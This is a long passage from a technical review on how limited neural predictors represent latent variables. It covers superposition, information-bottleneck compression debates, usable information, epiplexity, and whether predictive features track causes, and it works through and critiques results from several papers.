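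The way we score errors can determine whether a network drops features or overlaps them. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) gave 100 inputs, each active 2% of the time, to a network with 50 neurons. For each input, the network had to output the value if it was positive and zero otherwise. This is harder than storing the inputs, because the neurons that compute the function are also the bottleneck, and no later step removes interference from the outputs.

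When the network was trained on the average squared error, it handled half of the 100 inputs perfectly and ignored the others. When it was trained on the average fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well. The fourth power makes one large error add much more to the loss than several small ones, so ignoring an input completely carries a large penalty. Every exponent tested above 2 had this effect.

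The second network gave each input its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 combinations. To check that these combinations identified the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activity caused by one input and moved it to the neurons of another. In every case, the strongest output was then the one for the second input. Because inputs shared neurons, the network consistently gave outputs that were too small, which limits how much an active input leaks into the outputs of inactive ones.

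With the same data and the same 50 neurons, a trained network can either leave out half the latents or represent all of them slightly inaccurately.

### Measuring superposition

In the toy model, researchers can read the overlaps directly from W. In other networks they don't know the features in advance, so Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They then calculate three numbers.

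- pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activity in the sparse autoencoder.
- F = e^H is the effective number of features, where H is the entropy of these shares in nats.
- ψ = F/N is the effective number of features per neuron, for a layer with N neurons.

If four features have shares of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, H is 1.21 nats and F is 3.4, so ψ is 1.7 in a layer with two neurons. Bereska and colleagues define superposition as ψ above 1, and interpret it as compression beyond the point where the network could keep all features free of interference.

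Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models that squeezed 20 features into five neurons. Estimates from the sparse autoencoder correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the toy models' weights. In small networks trained on a logic task, F stopped growing as they lengthened the list of directions, provided the penalty on activity was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing because the sparse autoencoder split single features into finer ones. They therefore recommend using the measure to compare networks, not as an absolute count.

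The link to lossless compression is also weaker than the definition implies. F measures how evenly activity is spread over the features, but not how often features are active together, which determines the damage from overlap in the toy model. Two networks could therefore have the same ψ and very different amounts of interference.

One result from Bereska and colleagues does support the idea that superposition needs sparse features. When they compressed networks that reverse or sort short sequences, F settled at about 12 for reversing and 10 for sorting. With even fewer dimensions, the networks lost features and then failed at the task, and ψ never rose above 1. Bereska and colleagues suggest that these tasks use most of their features on every input, so the features can't share dimensions.

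They also followed a network as it learned to add numbers modulo 53. It used many features while memorising the answers, and the number of features dropped sharply when it found the general rule. Shai and colleagues' noisy transformers instead went from few dimensions to more. So training doesn't always progress from coarse to fine.

### Room to spare and no room

Elhage and colleagues proposed that superposition makes networks easy to fool because an attacker can exploit the interference it causes. If so, training a network on inputs altered to mislead it (adversarial training) should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers and found that the effect depended on how much capacity a network had for its task.

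Adversarial training increased the effective number of features by up to 100% when networks had two classes to tell apart, but reduced it by up to 60% when they had ten. Networks with eight hidden neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues call the two cases the abundance regime and the scarcity regime. In the abundance regime, a network can apparently add features that help it resist attacks, while in the scarcity regime it has to give some up.

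The overall trends were statistically clear but had exceptions. Moderate adversarial training sometimes added features and stronger training then removed them, and some networks had fewer features for two classes than for three. The experiments don't show that a change in superposition makes a network more or less robust.

### Merged, dropped or overlapping

The different experiments limit different things, and the networks lose different kinds of information.

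| Network | Main limit | Merged | Dropped | Stored with interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image autoencoder at 0.3 nats | Bits | Neighbouring positions | Rare positions, and details the task doesn't need | Not measured |
| Transformer on five noisy processes | Training time | Joint beliefs that agree about each part separately | Links between the parts, at first | Little, since the parts are nearly at right angles |
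| Toy model below the critical width | Dimensions | Nothing | Some features entirely | The remaining features |
| Toy model above the critical width | Dimensions | Nothing | Nothing | All features |

How a network loses information determines what an investigator can still recover. If the code merges two positions completely, no analysis of the code can separate them. An overlapping feature can usually be read when few others are active, but changing it also disturbs the features it overlaps with. If the network has dropped only the links between parts, its features for individual parts can look perfect while forecasts that depend on several parts are wrong.

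Directions can overlap for reasons other than a shortage of room. In the transformers that Shai and colleagues studied, the different parts had subspaces nearly at right angles. Within each subspace, though, pasts with similar forecasts lay in similar directions, so the overlap carried information about which situations resemble one another. Shai and colleagues dispute the assumption, common in research on superposition, that a network with enough dimensions would put all its concepts at right angles. Sparse autoencoders are partly based on this assumption.

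In the belief triangle, for example, the three corners point in directions 120 degrees apart, measured from the centre. The beliefs vary in only two dimensions, so the network would not need to separate the corners any further even if it had more room. Someone who treated certainty about each state as a separate feature would count three features in two dimensions, and might mistake this for a sign that the network was short of space.

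Other recent work supports the distinction. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) separates features that share dimensions for lack of room from features that share them because they are related in the data. According to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a network can arrange correlated features so that their interference strengthens the signal, and is more likely to do so when the bottleneck is tight or training penalises large weights. Bereska and colleagues' measure can't distinguish these cases because it treats features as independent, a limitation they acknowledge.

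## Is a limit in bits the right model of a limited predictor?

Rate-distortion theory and the information bottleneck both treat a predictor as a channel that can carry only a limited number of bits. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Fox, 2016) applies this idea to a whole agent, limiting the information that passes from its sensors and memory to its actions. If an agent's internal signals are noisy, such a limit describes something physical. But an ordinary neural network adds no noise when it runs, so the mutual information between its input and its activations (the numbers it computes inside) is usually either infinite or a constant that training can't change.

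### How one number can carry infinitely many bits

Suppose an input X has a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, and one unit of a network outputs wX, where w is a weight. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to the output, it carries

I = ½ log₂(1 + w²/s²)

bits about the input. With w = 1, that is 3.3 bits when s is 0.1 and 6.6 bits when s is 0.01. Every further tenfold cut in the noise adds another 3.3 bits, so without noise the information is infinite.

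*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) explains that the same problem affects whole networks with smooth, strictly increasing activation functions. If the input instead takes one of 4,096 equally likely values, almost any choice of weights gives each value a different set of activations. The activations then carry log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits of information about the input at every stage of training. A narrow layer doesn't lower this figure, because the network can encode differences between inputs as arbitrarily small differences in activation.

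Real computers round their numbers, which makes the information finite, but the rounding is usually too fine to merge many inputs. Goldfeld and colleagues tested a much coarser rounding on a network that classifies handwritten digits, recording only whether each unit's output was positive or negative. Nearly all of 10,000 images still had distinct codes in every layer throughout training.

To get an informative number of bits, researchers add imaginary noise to the activations or sort them into bins, and the number depends on the noise or bins they choose. With noise of standard deviation 1, a network with a weight of 1 gives 0.5 bits and one with a weight of 10 gives 3.3. But the two networks compute the same function if the second one's next layer divides by ten. *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) describes a family of linear networks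 that compute the same function but give different numbers of bits.

The image autoencoder with two corridors doesn't have this problem, because the noise in its code is part of the network and so puts a real limit on the number of bits the code can carry.

### Do networks compress as they train?

Rewarding a predictor only for accuracy does not encourage it to merge pasts with the same forecast. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) reported that ordinary training might still make networks discard irrelevant information. They trained small networks to give a yes-or-no label to each of 4,096 input patterns. They sorted each unit's output, which the tanh function kept between −1 and 1, into one of 30 bins.

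The layers gained information about the label in a short first phase of training, then lost information about the input in a much longer second phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using random samples of the data. They believed the compression largely explained why deep networks do well on new data.

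Saxe and colleagues published an objection in 2018. They reproduced the result, then replaced tanh with ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With ReLU, the measured information about the input rose throughout training.

When a tanh unit's output is sorted into bins, the measured information depends on the unit's weight, although the exact output determines the input at every weight. With a Gaussian input of variance 1 and 30 bins, a weight of 0.1 keeps most outputs near zero, and the binned output carries 2.6 bits. A weight of 1 spreads the outputs almost evenly over the bins and gives 4.9 bits. A weight of 100 pushes nearly all of them into the first or last bin and leaves 1.1 bits. The measured information therefore rises and then falls as the weight grows during training.

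Saxe and colleagues also questioned whether randomness in the training updates causes compression, and whether compression helps networks do well on new data. Tanh networks compressed just as much when every update used the full data set, which removes that randomness. Some networks compressed while overfitting, and linear networks could do well on new data without compressing.

One of their experiments does support selective forgetting. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the answer. Its total information about the inputs rose, but its information about the 70 irrelevant ones fell after an initial increase. The decrease happened while the network was still learning the relevant inputs, so measuring only total information would not have revealed it.

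Goldfeld and colleagues made the information a layer carries about its input well defined by adding real noise inside the network. In their simplest example, a single tanh unit has to separate the input 3 from the inputs −3, −1 and 1. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same output. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and if all four are distinguishable, the output carries 2 bits about the input. The outputs for −3, −1 and 1 then crowd together near −1 until the noise hides the differences between them, which leaves 0.81 bits. With more noise, those three are never distinguishable, so the information only rises. Whether the unit counts as compressing therefore depends on the noise level.

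Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the binned measurements had been tracking clustering, the tendency of inputs with the same label to end up close together. Clustering does occur, but it doesn't by itself erase information in a noiseless network, and it doesn't necessarily improve accuracy on new data. When they constrained the weights of a larger noisy network, the compression disappeared and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed.

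In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) avoided having to choose bins. They trained networks whose activations take only a limited set of values, so the information can be calculated exactly. The output layer always compressed, but the hidden layers did so only with some activation functions. Compression therefore isn't always an artefact of measurement, but it isn't a general law of training either. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) still describes the evidence for a compression phase as inconclusive and many earlier analyses as unreliable.

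Conklin and colleagues have since followed the training of three OLMo2 large language models. The models with 7 and 32 billion parameters expanded and then compressed. The 1-billion-parameter model also expanded, but then drifted slowly away from the theoretical bound. Across 47 models, the ratio of information about the output to information about the input had a correlation of 0.52 with benchmark performance.

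Their method compares the direction of each activation vector with a set of random reference directions and assigns it partly to each, a form of binning with soft edges. They say the result is an estimate relative to a sample of text, not the model's true entropy. The estimate can show that larger models come to treat inputs more alike at a chosen resolution, but not that the finer differences are gone or that a limit in bits forced the models to drop them.

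### When the obstacle is computation

Suppose a fishing crew receives tomorrow's weather report in cipher. The crew can store every symbol and knows the encryption method, but can't break the cipher before morning. With unlimited computing power they could recover the report, so the mutual information between the symbols and the weather is high. But they can't use the symbols to plan the day's fishing, and more storage wouldn't help.

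Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure for such cases. Let V be the set of prediction rules that an observer is able to use, including rules that ignore the evidence. The uncertainty about Y that remains given X is the smallest average surprise that any rule f in V can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(y|x).

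The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that X brings:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information.

Suppose two gauges each read 0 or 1 independently with equal probability, and a storm comes exactly when they disagree. Together the readings carry 1 bit of information about the storm. But an observer limited to logistic regression, which adds up weighted readings and turns the sum into a probability, can do no better than forecast a 50% chance every day, so the usable information is zero. Adding the product of the two readings as a third input raises the usable information to 1 bit.

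So processing can increase usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. For example, the image autoencoder's extra channel for aligned corridors added no information in Shannon's sense beyond what the positions already provided, but it put the answer in a form the attached classifier could use.

Usable information may also be asymmetric, with a cause useful for predicting its effect but the effect almost useless for inferring the cause. Ciphers, for example, rely on functions that are easy to compute but are thought to be very hard to reverse.

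The choice of V matters as much here as the choice of bins did earlier, but its meaning is clearer because it specifies the intended user of the information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can hold a lot of information about a quantity, but little usable information, if the encoding is highly nonlinear. If a linear probe fails to find a latent, the investigator therefore knows only that a linear reader couldn't use it, and later layers of the network might still be able to.

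### What a bounded observer can learn from data

Usable information concerns one chosen target. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much structure an observer with limited computing time can find in a whole data set. They build on the minimum description length principle, which favours the model with the smallest total of two lengths: the bits needed to describe the model and the bits needed to describe the data with its help. Among programs P that run within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises

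|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The first term, the length of the best program, is the epiplexity. The second is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to this observer.

Suppose a simple model takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 1,000 bits of the data unexplained, while a richer one takes 300 bits and leaves 700. The richer model has the smaller total, 1,000 bits compared with 1,100, so the epiplexity is 300 bits. If the richer model is too slow for the time limit, the epiplexity falls to 100 bits and the apparent randomness rises from 700 to 1,000, although the data are the same.

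Pseudorandom generators are the extreme case. Such a program might stretch a secret 256-bit random seed into a sequence of a million bits, but the sequence's Shannon entropy can't exceed 256 bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that if a generator is secure, its output looks almost completely random to any observer whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the output's length, and contains almost no structure that this observer could learn. The seed is a latent that determines every symbol, but no feasible predictor can use it.

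The exact quantities are impossible to compute in practice, so Finzi and colleagues estimate them by training neural networks. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls a long way and keeps falling for a long time, the network has absorbed a lot from the data. A stricter method usually gives a figure several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

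The experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own current colour and those of its two neighbours. The networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict it 48 steps later. Under rule 15 they soon predicted the result perfectly. Under rule 30 they made no progress, and under rule 54 they improved slowly and learned a great deal of structure. Shannon's measure doesn't distinguish the three rules, because they are equally short and the starting row fully determines the outcome under each.

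In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues made a latent progressively harder to infer. They ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid some of the starting cells from the network, which then predicted the final row cell by cell. The computation the network needed to reach the best possible score grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This would be expected if the network tries every combination of hidden values. The number of combinations doubles with each hidden cell, from 16 for four cells to 1,024 for ten, so doubling the computing budget would make up for only one more hidden cell.

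### Models that are more complicated than the world

A shortage of bits or dimensions makes a predictor's model simpler than its environment, but a shortage of computation can make the model more complex. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences from a random table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. They showed a network only part of the table, followed by a sequence. The generator only looks up entries in its table, but the network also learned to estimate the missing entries from the sequence. An investigator could find features in this network that help with the estimation and have no counterpart in the process that generated the data.

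Something similar may happen with rule 54, which produces patterns that move and collide. A predictor with enough time can apply the short rule repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues argue that one without enough time has to learn the kinds of patterns and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer description. In their experiment, epiplexity rose with computing power up to a threshold, then dropped abruptly as a network that worked through the intermediate steps became the better choice. The results measure description length, so they don't show whether the networks that did best below the threshold had a feature for each moving pattern.

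### Putting a price on inference

Epiplexity sets a fixed time limit, but a predictor may also be able to buy more computation if the result is worth it. *Compression-Driven Abstraction Under Limited Inference* therefore adds a third term to the description length:

bits for the model + bits for the data given the model + price × computation used for inference.

Suppose a rule takes 50 bits to store and saves half a bit on every forecast. If we ignore the effort of applying the rule, it saves as many bits as it takes to store after 100 forecasts. If applying it takes effort equivalent to 0.2 bits each time, the net saving is 0.3 bits per forecast, and recovering the 50 bits takes about 167 forecasts. If the effort is equivalent to more than half a bit, the rule is never worth storing, however much data and memory the predictor has. The account therefore predicts that performance improves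 suddenly when experience makes a rule or a symmetry worth adopting, and its small simulations reproduce these improvements.

As with other resource-rational theories, a theorist who is free to choose the price can justify almost any omission.

When inference takes a lot of computation, a predictor may not hold even a rough version of the ideal belief state. Davis, in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, notes that even approximate Bayesian inference takes too long for many common problems, and that simple heuristics sometimes do better with the same resources. He proposes choosing the representation together with the procedure that uses it. The best representation for a simple heuristic could then fail to correspond to probabilities over latents at all.

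### What each kind of limit removes

| Scarce resource | What a predictor loses first | What determines the loss | What would bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | Latents with little variance or little weight in the task | How much error each latent still contributes | A higher rate or higher stakes |
| Dimensions | Correlations between latents, and rare features | How many numbers the full belief requires, and how often features occur together | More dimensions |
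| Computation | Latents that are hard to infer from the observations | The work between the observation and the latent | More time, or the same information in a simpler form |

The predictions conflict most clearly over the enciphered weather report. Its content matters more to the crew than anything else they could know, so a theory that counts only bits predicts that they will keep it longest. Under a limit on computation, they cannot decipher the report, so they never have its content. The reverse case is a small, harmless fluctuation that anyone can read directly from a gauge. A predictor short of bits drops it first, but a noiseless network with plenty of numerical precision may keep it because nothing forces the network to discard it.

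The prediction about dimensions needs more caution. Ignoring correlations saves dimensions, but the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained ignored them even when they had more than enough dimensions to represent them. Missing correlations alone therefore don't show that a network was short of dimensions.

Predictors can also trade one resource for another, as the image autoencoder did when it used part of its code so that its classifier had less to compute. At its lowest capacity, the limit in bits forced it to drop some information, but which information it dropped depended partly on what the classifier could compute.

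## Does a feature that predicts well stand for a cause?

Suppose one thermostat controls two radiators, one in the kitchen and one in the hall. Their heat outputs, C1 and C2, are each scaled to a variance of 1, and the shared thermostat gives them a correlation of 0.8. Both are causal variables, because turning up either radiator by hand warms the room it is in.

A predictor has to track both outputs with a limited number of bits, and errors in either count equally. The independent components of this pair are the sum and the difference, which have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 after division by √2. Under reverse water-filling, the difference gets no bits until the error left in the sum has fallen to 0.2, which takes

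½ × log₂(1.8/0.2) ≈ 1.58 bits.

With a smaller budget, the best code keeps only the sum, which is neither of the two causes.

An investigator could easily mistake this feature for the kitchen radiator. Half the sum is the best estimate of C1, and if the predictor stores the sum exactly, the squared error is only 0.1. The feature then accounts for 90% of the variation in C1. Now someone disconnects the hall radiator from the thermostat and sets it at random, with the same variance as before. The estimate is off by (C1 − C2)/2, so the squared error rises from

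(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8)/4 = 0.1 to (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

Half the sum is still the best estimate of C1. Fitting a new readout doesn't help, because the information that would improve the estimate is gone.

Forecasts fail in the same way. Suppose the kitchen warms by one degree for each unit of the kitchen radiator's output, C1, and doesn't respond to the hall radiator's output, C2. A predictor that has only the sum raises its forecast by half a degree when either output goes up by one unit. But the kitchen warms by a full degree if someone turns up only the kitchen radiator by one unit, and not at all if they turn up only the hall radiator. The code was optimal for the data, but the two outputs seldom differed much in that data.

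### The predictive-causal gap

In this example the predictor blends two causes because they vary together. Kejun Liu (2026), in *The Predictive-Causal Gap*, argues for something stronger, that training for prediction systematically draws features towards the wrong variables. Liu divides the world into a system s, which a modeller cares about, and an environment e, which is everything else. In the simplest version each is a single number:

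next s = 0.05 × s − 0.90 × e + noise,
next e = 0.98 × e + noise.

The noise variance is 0.05 in s and 0.10 in e. A feature is a weighted sum of s and e whose squared weights add up to 1. The predictor forecasts the feature's next value from its present value, and the loss is the mean squared error of the best linear forecast.

Liu proves that in some stable worlds of this kind, the feature with the lowest loss is never s alone and always gives e more weight than s. As a corollary, more capacity can't make s alone the best choice again, because allowing more flexible features can only lower the minimum loss.

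Liu also trained small neural networks to compute the feature in 539 versions of this world, with five random starts each, for a total of 2,695 runs. "Causal fidelity" is the share of a feature's sensitivity that is to s, so it is 1 for a feature that responds only to s and 0 for one that responds only to e. Its mean was 0.49, and only 2.5% of runs exceeded 0.70. Liu's explanation is that slow or less noisy variables are easier to predict, so a predictor tracks them whether or not they are the variables of interest.

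### A feature that wins by hardly moving

The loss in the theorem can be rewritten as

loss = variance of the feature × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the feature's present and next values. A feature can therefore achieve a low loss by being predictable or by barely varying. Limiting the weights doesn't prevent this, because two variables with large swings can cancel each other out.

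We can check which of these happened using only Liu's figures for the variances and covariance of s and e. The last column of the table shows the loss divided by the feature's variance.

| Feature | Variance | ρ | Liu's loss | Share of variance left unpredicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s alone | 2.31 | 0.96 | 0.174 | 7.5% |
| e alone | 2.53 | 0.98 | 0.100 | 4.0% |
| 0.72s + 0.69e (lowest loss) | 0.074 | 0.04 | 0.074 | 99.8% |
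| 0.48s − 0.88e | 4.44 | 0.987 | 0.117 | 2.6% |

The winning feature can hardly be predicted from its own past. It is close to the least predictable feature that can be built from s and e, and it wins because its variance is tiny. Since s is roughly −0.9 times the previous value of e, adding s and e in nearly equal parts cancels their slow shared movement and leaves mostly new noise. The example doesn't satisfy the theorem's last clause either, because the winning feature gives slightly more weight to s than to e.

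Without the coupling between s and e, the system feature (s alone), which has perfect "causal fidelity", does better than the environment on the same loss (0.05 against 0.10). This is again because s hardly varies. Its variance is only about 0.05, and its past predicts almost none of it (ρ is also 0.05), whereas the environment has a correlation of 0.98.

Liu also added a compression penalty that grows with the feature's variance, but it didn't bring the feature back to s. Liu notes in the supplement that the direction of smallest variance lies at almost exactly the same angle as the direction of lowest loss, and concludes that prediction and compression reinforce each other. A simpler explanation is that the prediction loss already penalized variance.

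### What a scaled criterion chooses

If we divide the loss by the variance, the best feature is 0.48s − 0.88e, in the last row of the table. Because s is roughly a negative copy of the previous e, this feature is close to a weighted average of the last two values of e. It changes more smoothly than e, which makes it slightly easier to predict. So even after this correction, the best feature still reflects mainly the environment, and does so more strongly than its weights suggest.

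The result also holds when the predictor has to forecast something it can't shrink. In the supplement, Liu considers a feature that must predict the next values of both s and e. The same covariance figures give a total error of about 0.15 for a feature that tracks only e and 0.42 for one that tracks only s. No predictor could have an error below 0.15, because that is the variance of the noise. Even when the target is the next value of s alone, e predicts it better than s does, with an error of 0.05 compared with 0.17.

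But e predicts s so well because it drives s. Raising e by one unit lowers the next s by 0.90, while raising s by one unit raises the next s by 0.05 and leaves e unchanged. By the usual test, which is to set a variable and see what changes, e is the more important cause of the next s, yet a feature that tracked e perfectly would have a "causal fidelity" of zero. The metric measures how closely a feature matches the variables the modeller has chosen to call the system.

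A modeller who needs s still has the same problem as with the radiators. The correlation between s and e is −0.97, so a feature that tracks only e recovers 94% of the variation in s. But if someone set s at random, the feature would carry no information about s.

The network runs are harder to interpret. A fidelity of 0.49, close to the 0.51 that the linear winner in the table would score, means that the feature responds about equally to s and e, not that it tracks the environment. Liu reports that the networks' loss was 99.3% lower than the best linear feature's, but describes no limit on the size of their outputs. Dividing every output by 12 would reduce the loss by the same percentage without improving the predictions.

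Liu also reports that with 10 to 100 environment variables, the best linear feature barely depended on s. Liu's figures don't seem to match the stated settings. With ten environment variables, the variance of s is at most about 0.49, and its loss can't exceed its variance. Yet Liu gives 0.60 as the average amount by which the best feature beats s.

### The nonlinear test

Liu's last experiment needs to be judged separately, because its networks predict observations and can't lower their loss by shrinking a feature. A slowly varying environment pushes on the system, a Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a spring that stiffens as it stretches. All 100 small recurrent networks saw both variables, but 51 had to predict both and 49 had to predict only the system, which Liu calls "operational grounding".

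Liu counted a network as dominated by the environment if one of its hidden units correlated more strongly with e than any unit did with s. By this measure, the environment dominated 55% of the 51 networks that predicted both variables and 24% of the 49 that predicted only the system. The difference is statistically clear, but in nearly every network the strongest correlations with e and s were within 5% of each other. When Liu required the correlation with e to be at least 5% higher, only one network still counted as dominated by the environment, and it was one that predicted both variables. The supplement describes this signal as weak.

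Liu gives more weight to what happened when the environment changed. Tripling the rate at which e returns to its average and doubling the size of its random shocks multiplied the median error by 1.82 for networks that predicted both variables, but left it unchanged (1.00) for networks that predicted only the system. Liu concludes that the networks predicting both variables had learned fragile representations.

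The extra noise alone could explain most of this. The shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3 in s and 0.2 in e, and the change raises the latter to 0.4. Suppose Liu scored each network on whatever it was trained to predict. A perfect forecaster of both variables, with full knowledge of the new environment, would then see its error grow by a factor of

(0.09 + 0.16)/(0.09 + 0.04) = 1.92.

A perfect forecaster of s alone would perform as well as before, since the shocks to s have not changed. A test for fragile representations would have to score both groups on s only.

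Liu's results support the modest claim that a predictor required to forecast everything will use its capacity on whatever reduces its error most, which may not be what the modeller wants. They don't establish that prediction leads away from causes.

### The argument that prediction filters out noise

Other researchers see the preference for predictable variables as a strength. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a network that encodes each observation and learns to predict the code of the next one, without reconstructing the observation. Its designers add a term to the loss that keeps the codes varied, because the network could otherwise predict perfectly by giving every observation the same code, a failure known as collapse. The winning feature in Liu's theorem is a partial version of this failure.

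Huang (2026) argues in *VJEPA* that such networks can ignore nuisance, meaning variation irrelevant to the future. Suppose each observation consists of a signal and a nuisance, and the nuisance doesn't help predict the next code once the signal is known. A network that has to reconstruct the observation must encode both, because leaving out any of the nuisance increases its error, but a network that only predicts the next code does equally well whether or not it encodes the nuisance.

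Huang tested this with 20 observed numbers that mixed a four-dimensional signal with a four-dimensional distractor, and limited each network's code to four dimensions. At the highest noise level, the distractor had more variance than the signal. The table gives the share of the signal's variance that a linear readout recovered from new data.

| Network | Signal recovered |
|---|---|
| Reconstructs the current observation | 50% |
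| Predicts the next observation | 58% |
| Predicts the next code (JEPA) | 93% |
| Predicts a distribution over the next code (VJEPA) | 87% |

So predicting observations and predicting codes can lead to very different features. A network that predicts observations has to account for as much of their variance as possible, including the variance that comes from the distractor. For a network that predicts codes with a fixed variance, making the codes predictable matters more than making them account for the observations.

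However, the distractor in this test was partly predictable. It kept 90% of its value from one step to the next, so its past predicted 81% of its variance. The signal rotated with very little noise and was even more predictable. The experiment therefore supports the claim, also implied by the scaled version of Liu's criterion, that these networks favor the more predictable of two sources.

The theoretical argument also shows only that a network can drop nuisance information without predicting any worse. Dropping it is favoured only when there is a penalty on memory, as with merging pasts that have the same forecast. In a later paper, Huang worked out a small case exactly. Each symbol in a binary sequence depends on the two before it, and a predictor sees the last three, so there are eight possible histories and 4,140 ways to group them. With a small penalty on memory, the best grouping always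 dropped the oldest symbol, which reduced the stored information from 2.50 to 1.93 bits without affecting prediction. With a slightly larger penalty, the best grouping had only two states and began to lose useful information.

### Steady noise and erratic causes

Huang's argument fails if the nuisance can be predicted from its own past. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) added noise to videos of a moving dot and a swinging pendulum. When they redrew the noise for every frame, the networks still learned the dot's position and the pendulum's angle about as well as networks trained directly on those quantities. When they kept one noise pattern throughout each recording, the features represented the pattern instead. With strong noise, estimates of the position or angle from these features were little better than guesses, and using more and longer recordings didn't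 help.

These networks learn by picking the correct next code from a set of alternatives. If the alternatives come from other recordings, the network can identify the right one from the fixed pattern alone. Gulati and Nemenman therefore took the alternatives from other moments in the same recording. These all share the pattern, so the network has to use the motion. This largely solved the problem, provided each recording covered a wide enough range of positions. The largest remaining errors occurred with noise that changed over about the length of a recording.

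A predictor can also fail in the opposite way, by dropping a cause because it is unpredictable. In *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026), a small patch in the corner of each image is either on or off and determines which of two actions earns a reward. Its state is random at every step, so knowing it doesn't help predict the next image. By Huang's definition the patch is pure nuisance, even though switching it would change which action earns the reward.

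A linear readout identified the patch's state from a JEPA's code only 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. Raising the number of dimensions from 16 to 1,024 increased this to just 56%, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of capacity. When Pendharkar also trained the network to predict the reward, accuracy reached 77% with reward labels on only 2% of the steps, and 100% with labels on all of them. A network trained to reconstruct the images also kept the patch, but it kept patches that had no effect on the reward as well.

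Liu's worry is justified when the steadiest things in the data, such as a stain on the lens, are irrelevant to the modeller. Huang's argument works when the irrelevant things change less predictably than the relevant ones. A variable's causal role doesn't directly affect whether either condition holds.

### Features that predict only as a group

A predictor can keep a cause because knowing it helps to predict its effects. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) points out that earlier accounts judged each feature separately, by how well it predicts its own future, so they would expect a JEPA to ignore a traffic light that changes at random. The paper proves that a perfectly trained JEPA whose codes have a fixed entropy keeps the set of features whose present values together carry the most information about the set's own next values.

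Suppose a traffic light is red or green at random at every step, and a cyclist's next move depends entirely on the light's current colour. The light's colour gives no information about its next colour, and the cyclist's move gives none about the cyclist's next move, so each provides 0 bits when judged separately. Together they provide 1 bit about what happens next, because the light's current colour determines the cyclist's next move.

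Whether the network keeps the light and the cyclist depends on what else it could store. Together they have an entropy of 2 bits, as do two unrelated switches that are each on half the time. If each switch stays as it is with probability 0.9, the switches carry 1.06 bits about their own future, and the network should store them instead of the light and the cyclist. If that probability is 0.85, the switches carry only 0.78 bits, and the network should keep the light and the cyclist.

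Levy and colleagues tested this with pairs of images next to a two-coloured light. At each step, they replaced one of the images, and they varied the probability that the light determined which one. The higher this probability, the more accurately a readout could recover the light's colour from the network's code, although the next colour was always random. In another experiment, they made one pair of images better at predicting each other. The network then represented a second, unrelated pair less well, even though nothing about that pair had changed. The networks' codes had only three dimensions, and the experiments test the direction of each effect, not its size in realistic data.

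This account explains why a JEPA dropped Pendharkar's patch when it didn't have to predict the reward. The patch affected only the reward, so the network represented none of the patch's effects, and had no use for the patch, unless it had to predict the reward.

Still, the criterion can't distinguish a cause from a perfect stand-in. Suppose a pedestrian signal always shows the opposite colour to the traffic light. A code that stores the pedestrian signal and the cyclist also scores 1 bit. The two codes give the same forecasts until someone sets the pedestrian signal by hand. After that, the code that stores the pedestrian signal can forecast wrongly, because the cyclist still follows the traffic light.

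Training on the results of a predictor's own actions might help, because actions can break such correlations. Levy and colleagues expect a network that receives the agent's actions to favour features that the agent can affect, but they haven't tested this with real actions. According to *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026), most earlier methods of this kind were meant to predict and control well, not to recover the underlying causal state. Pendharkar gave the actions to one group of networks, but a readout from their codes identified the patch only 52% of the time. None of the available actions could change the patch, so they didn't make it easier to predict.

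## When can a coarse variable be acted on as a cause?

The sum of the two radiators' outputs helps predict how warm the kitchen will get, but setting the sum to 2 has no single effect on the kitchen's temperature, because only the kitchen radiator warms the kitchen. Setting the sum does determine the total heat entering the house, however it is split between the radiators.

### One cholesterol level, two risks

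Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe a hypothetical medical case of this kind. In their example, total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL is high in 40%, independently of each other. The shares of people in the table are calculated from these figures.

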